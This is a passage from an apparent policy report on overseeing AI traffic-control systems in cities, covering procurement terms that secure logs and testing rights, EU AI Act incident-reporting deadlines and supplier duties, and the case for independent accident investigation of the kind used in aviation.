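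A city can get these most easily before it signs the contract. The contract can give the city its own copy of the logs in a readable format, notice of every update, the results of fault tests and the right to have an outside expert test the system. It can also require the supplier to keep old versions. Amsterdam drew up standard terms for this, which became a basis for the EU's model clauses for buying AI. Amsterdam's terms separate information about the system's design and individual decisions from access to source code, so a supplier can provide that information without publishing the code.

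The Omnibus helps a company or city that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The company or city takes over the supplier's legal duties, but the original supplier must give it technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A city that wants to connect a forecasting tool directly to its traffic signals should first check whether the supplier has set this restriction.

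### Who investigates an accident?

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority and investigate it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authority, the supplier may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The ambulance patient's brain damage would count as serious, but a four-minute delay caused by the same fault would not if it did no harm. A one-day breakdown of a city's signals might not count as "irreversible".

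A supplier knows its product best but also has the most to lose from an investigation's findings. After the San Francisco power cut, both main accounts came from interested parties. Aviation has a better model, in which independent investigators look for causes and recommend changes, and leave blame and compensation to the courts. EU law requires independent investigation bodies for aviation, rail and shipping, but not for roads. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate road crashes, as it did after the Uber crash in Tempe, but it investigates only a few.

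A full inquiry is slow and expensive. The one in Tempe took 20 months, which would be excessive for a badly timed green light. A city could reserve independent investigation for deaths, serious injuries, blocked emergency vehicles and failures that affect many junctions at once, and have its own engineers review the rest. In either case, someone has to copy the logs and secure the cabinet within hours, before a technician replaces the broken loop and restarts the software.
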